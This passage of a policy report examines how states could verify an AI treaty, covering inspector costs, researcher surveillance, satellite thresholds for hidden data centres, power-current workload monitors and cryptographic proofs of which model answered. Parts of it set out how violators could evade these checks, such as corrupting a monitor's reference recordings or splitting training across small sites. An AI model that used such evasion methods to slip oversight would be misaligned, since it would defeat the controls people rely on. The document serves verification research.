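Baker concludes that the direct costs would be either lower than those of nuclear safeguards or "roughly similar", by which he means less than ten times as high. He calls these estimates extremely rough, and they leave out the cost of building control features into chips and any loss of computing speed. Staffing might still be manageable, since the system would need 2,000 inspectors if each of 1,000 data centres had two in residence, as an American nuclear plant does.

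The estimate assumes that a violation would take at least 10,000 chips running for a year, so it does not apply to MIRI's limit. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By Baker's formula, inspectors would have to examine about 3 million of these chips a year to have a 90% chance of noticing that 17 were missing. Cameras and exit checks would reduce the number, but they work only in places inspectors already know about. Baker expected inspections to protect privacy by covering data centres but not households. If the limit fell to a handful of chips, the search would extend to universities and small firms, and eventually to people with powerful computers at home.

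It is harder to estimate how much secrecy would hinder verification. Dodge and Hochberg believe that proprietary models make effective verification impossible, since no company will show its rivals what it has built. Baker's evidence from nuclear inspections is more encouraging. The IAEA reported in 1998 that it had handled confidential information since 1970 without a single substantiated leak. But some checks on AI would expose more than nuclear inspections do, because they require access to code. Harack and colleagues expect "severe political challenges" on top of the technical ones for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. Governments might exempt military sites to get a treaty signed, but a secret project could then hide in them.

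### Watching researchers

Restrictions on research would intrude further into people's lives. Scher describes 28 methods that governments might use to verify compliance, though he thinks some might prove undesirable on closer inspection. The table shows a selection, and its last column combines his caveats with gaps that follow from how the methods work.

| Method | What it involves | What it would miss |
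|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Secure channels, rewards, asylum for informants and their families | Projects whose staff stay silent |
| International search warrants | Searches of property, files and computers, perhaps with a judge's approval | Projects that nobody suspects |
| Lie detection | Polygraph tests for researchers and officials | Unknown, since scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable |
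| Controlled workplaces | Monitoring software on work devices, no personal devices | People outside declared organisations |
| Code review by AI | Automatic screening of code, experiment logs and documents | Code that deceives the reviewer or never reaches it |
| Monitoring of inference | Software that checks users' requests and models' answers | Disguised requests, and anything on unmonitored chips |

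Several of these have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, but none has ever done so. Members of an AI treaty may likewise hesitate to use powers they have all agreed to.

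Scher estimates that a ban would require watching thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important ones stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Most people would probably obey a ban. Scher estimates that total effort on such research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

The remaining few would be hard to find, because much AI research needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half came from work on fewer than eight H100s. He describes a cluster of that size as "effectively undetectable". But ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips. MIRI and Scher therefore propose that anyone training a model above a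 certain size on monitored chips should have to submit the code, and that inspectors should check that it uses only known methods. A new technique would be evidence of banned research. The check would fail if the group had a large enough data centre of its own.

Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that careless inspectors could leak secrets. These risks are small for whistleblower channels and much larger for monitoring software on researchers' devices. Neither Scher nor MIRI has yet defined exactly which research that software would look for. Scher suggests designing automatic checks that call in a human only when they find something suspicious. He remains unsure how easily states could verify a research ban.

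Automating AI research might ease the concern about liberty, since monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But it would also make violations harder to detect. A secret project now needs chips and human experts, and the experts could reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only the chips, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge.

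## Estimates and experiments on hidden chips and declared data centres

The lower a treaty sets its limit on computing power, the smaller the secret sites that inspectors have to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, looked for the "breaking point" of several search methods. A method's breaking point is the cluster size below which it stops working. They concluded that as limits fall, the search for hidden chips would fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

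### How small a site satellites can find

A data centre stands out from other buildings mainly because of its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and turn almost all of it into heat. They would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

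The figure of 10,000 chips is based on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that one analysis cannot establish the smallest site a better-equipped searcher could find, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. They are nevertheless more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart, who thought a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips.

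Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, the load of about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary American businesses draw a similar amount.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state could disguise the building, put it underground or generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that searchers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a state would struggle to hide the largest. They also looked for an upper bound, using Epoch AI's data, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could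 trace many of the rest and would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary commercial use, but 1% of the million would be enough for a cluster of 10,000.

### Data centres under the sea

Some researchers have worried that a state might hide a data centre on the seabed, where the water would cool it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 H100s could complete a training run there. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW, and servers and network switches would bring the total to about 150 MW. Scaling up Koopmanschap and Barten's figure gives a total of about 100 MW. An undersea power cable could carry either load.

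Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by reseating a connector or cleaning a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays. The project would also need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, and no independently verified underwater capsule has been that powerful.

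Once such a site was running, outsiders would struggle to find it. In most open coastal water, natural changes in temperature would mask its heat. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres of the site, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and they would pick up a hum much like that of a wind farm or a ship's generator. Teague and colleagues think observers would have a much better chance of detecting the site during construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables required, and satellites can track the ships.

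They conclude that a state is more likely to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines. This makes one exotic possibility less worrying but gives little reassurance about sites on land. The obstacles they describe come mostly from the project's size and so would do less to discourage a small project.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

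The time a training run takes is

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that the chips reach in practice. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, would therefore take 10,000 H100s about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. With 8-bit arithmetic at half the theoretical speed, the times in the table would be about 60% shorter.

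| H100s | Power | What an outside observer could notice | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months |

A site with 1,000 H100s is much too small for satellites to find reliably, yet it could exceed the draft's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. Even a site large enough for satellites to find could finish a run of that size in three days, so searchers would have to find it during construction. Remote detection alone therefore cannot verify compliance with the limit.

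A higher ceiling would be easier to police. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with numerical ceilings, of which MIRI's is the strictest. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s almost eight years and 100,000 H100s about nine and a half months. Satellites would have a reasonable chance of finding a site that could finish such a run soon enough to matter, unless the state hid it well. But the higher ceiling would also let developers legally train much more powerful models.

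Governments that want the lower ceiling have to rely on tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking from the factory to work at almost any threshold. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a secret factory for advanced chips is not currently feasible. With reliable tracking, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. However, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that states track chips properly, and they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's work.

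### Falling computing needs and distributed training

A ceiling on computing power that inspectors can enforce today may become too high to be safe as training methods improve. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the size at which satellite detection breaks down, could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. Suppose that training a dangerous model today would take 10²⁷ FLOP, about 32 times as much. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, the same cluster could train that model in three months after a little over three years.

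The result depends heavily on how fast computing needs fall. If they fell tenfold each year, perhaps because AI systems had taken over much of the research, the same change would take only a year and a half. If a research ban slowed progress to a third of its present rate, in line with MIRI's guess, it would take about nine and a half years. Restrictions on research are hard to verify, but even a ban that some researchers evaded could keep detection useful for several more years.

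More efficient chips cause a similar problem. Satellites and electricity records reveal a site's power use and cooling, so the detection threshold is about 10 MW, however many chips that powers. If a new chip does twice as much work for the same electricity, a 10 MW site can hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

Distributed training could also let a state avoid building one large site. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would not look unusual from above, and together they would finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, even if slow connections between them made training half as efficient as at a single site.

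Spreading training across several sites creates risks for the violator. Each site needs its own staff, any of whom might inform on the project. The sites must also constantly exchange corrections to the model over outside lines, where eavesdroppers could notice the traffic, whereas in a single data centre it stays on the internal network. Training methods that exchange less data would make this traffic harder to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to make any given threshold harder to maintain, and they leave open whether consumer graphics cards could also contribute to a violation.

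### Watching a chip's electric current

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to check what the chips are doing. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published on 24 November 2026, reports what appears to be the first experimental test of Scher and Thiergart's proposal to compare power readings with a baseline.

Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. Its declared work was processing users' prompts, generating answers and idling. A statistical program learned how the current behaved during these activities and raised an alarm when it departed from that pattern. Kimpson gave the program no examples of training, so inspectors would not have to guess in advance how a cheat might disguise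 training.

The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also tested continuous monitoring by hiding 188 episodes of training among ordinary inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours and answered requests for less than half an hour, so there is too little data to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during normal service. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be unmanageable if inspectors monitored each chip separately, since a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, and the monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the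 chip did ordinary computing unrelated to AI.

The reference recording is the weakest part of the method. Inspectors need one set of recordings to teach the program to recognise declared work, and another to decide how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. If both sets omit a declared activity, the monitor raises constant alarms and the inspectors notice their mistake. In one trial, Kimpson used only recordings of a model writing answers for the first set, but included idle time in the second. The idle signal was so unlike the first set that it pushed the alarm level above the level hidden training reached. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms during declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

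An operator could cause this failure on purpose by training while inspectors make the recordings used to set the alarm level. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings completely hid the disguised run that was hardest to detect. Kimpson compares the problem to one in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors match warheads against a template and must first make sure the template is genuine.

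Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days, because a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also test the monitor with their own training runs, including disguised ones, because a corrupted monitor may still recognise ordinary training but miss a disguised version.

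Two other experiments in 2026 used programs that had learned from examples of both training and inference. Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp's program recognised training with 97% accuracy in types of model it had not seen before, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of chip. Detection fell to 48–88% for Gargiulo and Kulp's program and 43% for Rahman and Tajdari's when training was hidden by one unfamiliar disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98% with an additional test. Kimpson tested neither this disguise nor an opponent who adjusts a disguise after studying the monitor.

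A commercial data centre runs many models on thousands of chips, and inspectors would have to record every kind of declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the power use of a whole data centre and found that a monitor could detect training hidden in declared inference, but nobody has yet shown that the method works in a real one. The experiment is much stronger evidence for the physical principle than for a working inspection system.

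### Proving which model answered

Inspectors who compare hashes to confirm which model a company is running have to trust the chip that calculates the hashes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method that removes the need for this trust. The company first commits to a model by publishing a short file that fixes its parameters without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a cryptographic proof that this exact model generated the answer, which anyone with the file can check.

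Anthropic built a prototype called FlashProve with researchers from the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reported tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment took about 39 minutes to prepare and covered roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 21 seconds.

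Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. That is too much for any company to prove every answer, but inspectors could choose a random sample after the company had recorded its answers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add roughly 7–9% to the computing the service needs. If a company gave a million answers and 1% of them came from an undeclared model, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one of those.

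Companies have their own reason to want proof of which version of a model is running, because it would reveal whether an intruder or a disloyal employee had tampered with the model. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* called such proof technically tractable and commercially useful. Anthropic suggests that it could also help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. But it would cover only the answers a company submits for checking. A company could prove that all its answers were genuine and still train a new model on other chips in the same building, so inspectors would also need an account of how it used those chips.

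FlashProve is still a prototype. Its developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical reasoning, to show that the protocol is sound. They do not promise that the protocol, the paper and the working code match exactly, and people still have to manually check the code that produces the proofs.

### Shutdown, inference only or limited training

Governments can make verification easier by permitting less, and the simplest rule is to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when monitoring leaves doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. However, people then lose every service the building provides, and its owner loses the income. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to join an agreement if permitted work can continue.

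A rule that allows limited training, as MIRI's draft does, is the hardest to check because inspectors would have to establish how large each run was and which model it changed. Kimpson's results suggest that power readings would help little. When training made up 7% of the recordings used to teach the program what declared work looked like, it no longer detected any other runs of a common kind of training. Any legal training would have to be included in those recordings. Inspectors would then depend more on reading code and re-running samples of the work, which expose more of the company's secrets.

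Allowing inference but no training is a compromise. Users keep the existing services, and inspectors can treat any sign of training as a violation. They could also make training physically impractical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes two ways of doing this:

- Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Training builds up its results gradually, so each wipe would delete a new version of the model before anyone could copy it to the machines that serve users.
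- Recalculating the answers that leave the data centre. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many trial answers, which an operator might smuggle out to train a model elsewhere. Recalculation would leave less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity for hidden data.

Either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. By the same account, finding a way around them might take at least a year, although this is a guess. Introducing the measures might also take about a year, so governments would have roughly two years to develop better verification. They could then consider allowing some training again.

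The argument for starting with inference only is therefore mainly about time. The guess of a year assumes that AI systems are not rapidly speeding up research, but the rule would leave the most capable existing models running. If those models could do AI research well, a company or state could use them to look for a way around the restrictions. The rule would also prevent developers from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault.

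*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, give inspectors too little information to prevent covert development or use of AI. It proposes capturing evidence of each job in a form that the operator cannot change later. Inspectors could then investigate a suspicious job afterwards, but these records would bring back much of the cost and loss of secrecy that an inference-only rule was meant to avoid.
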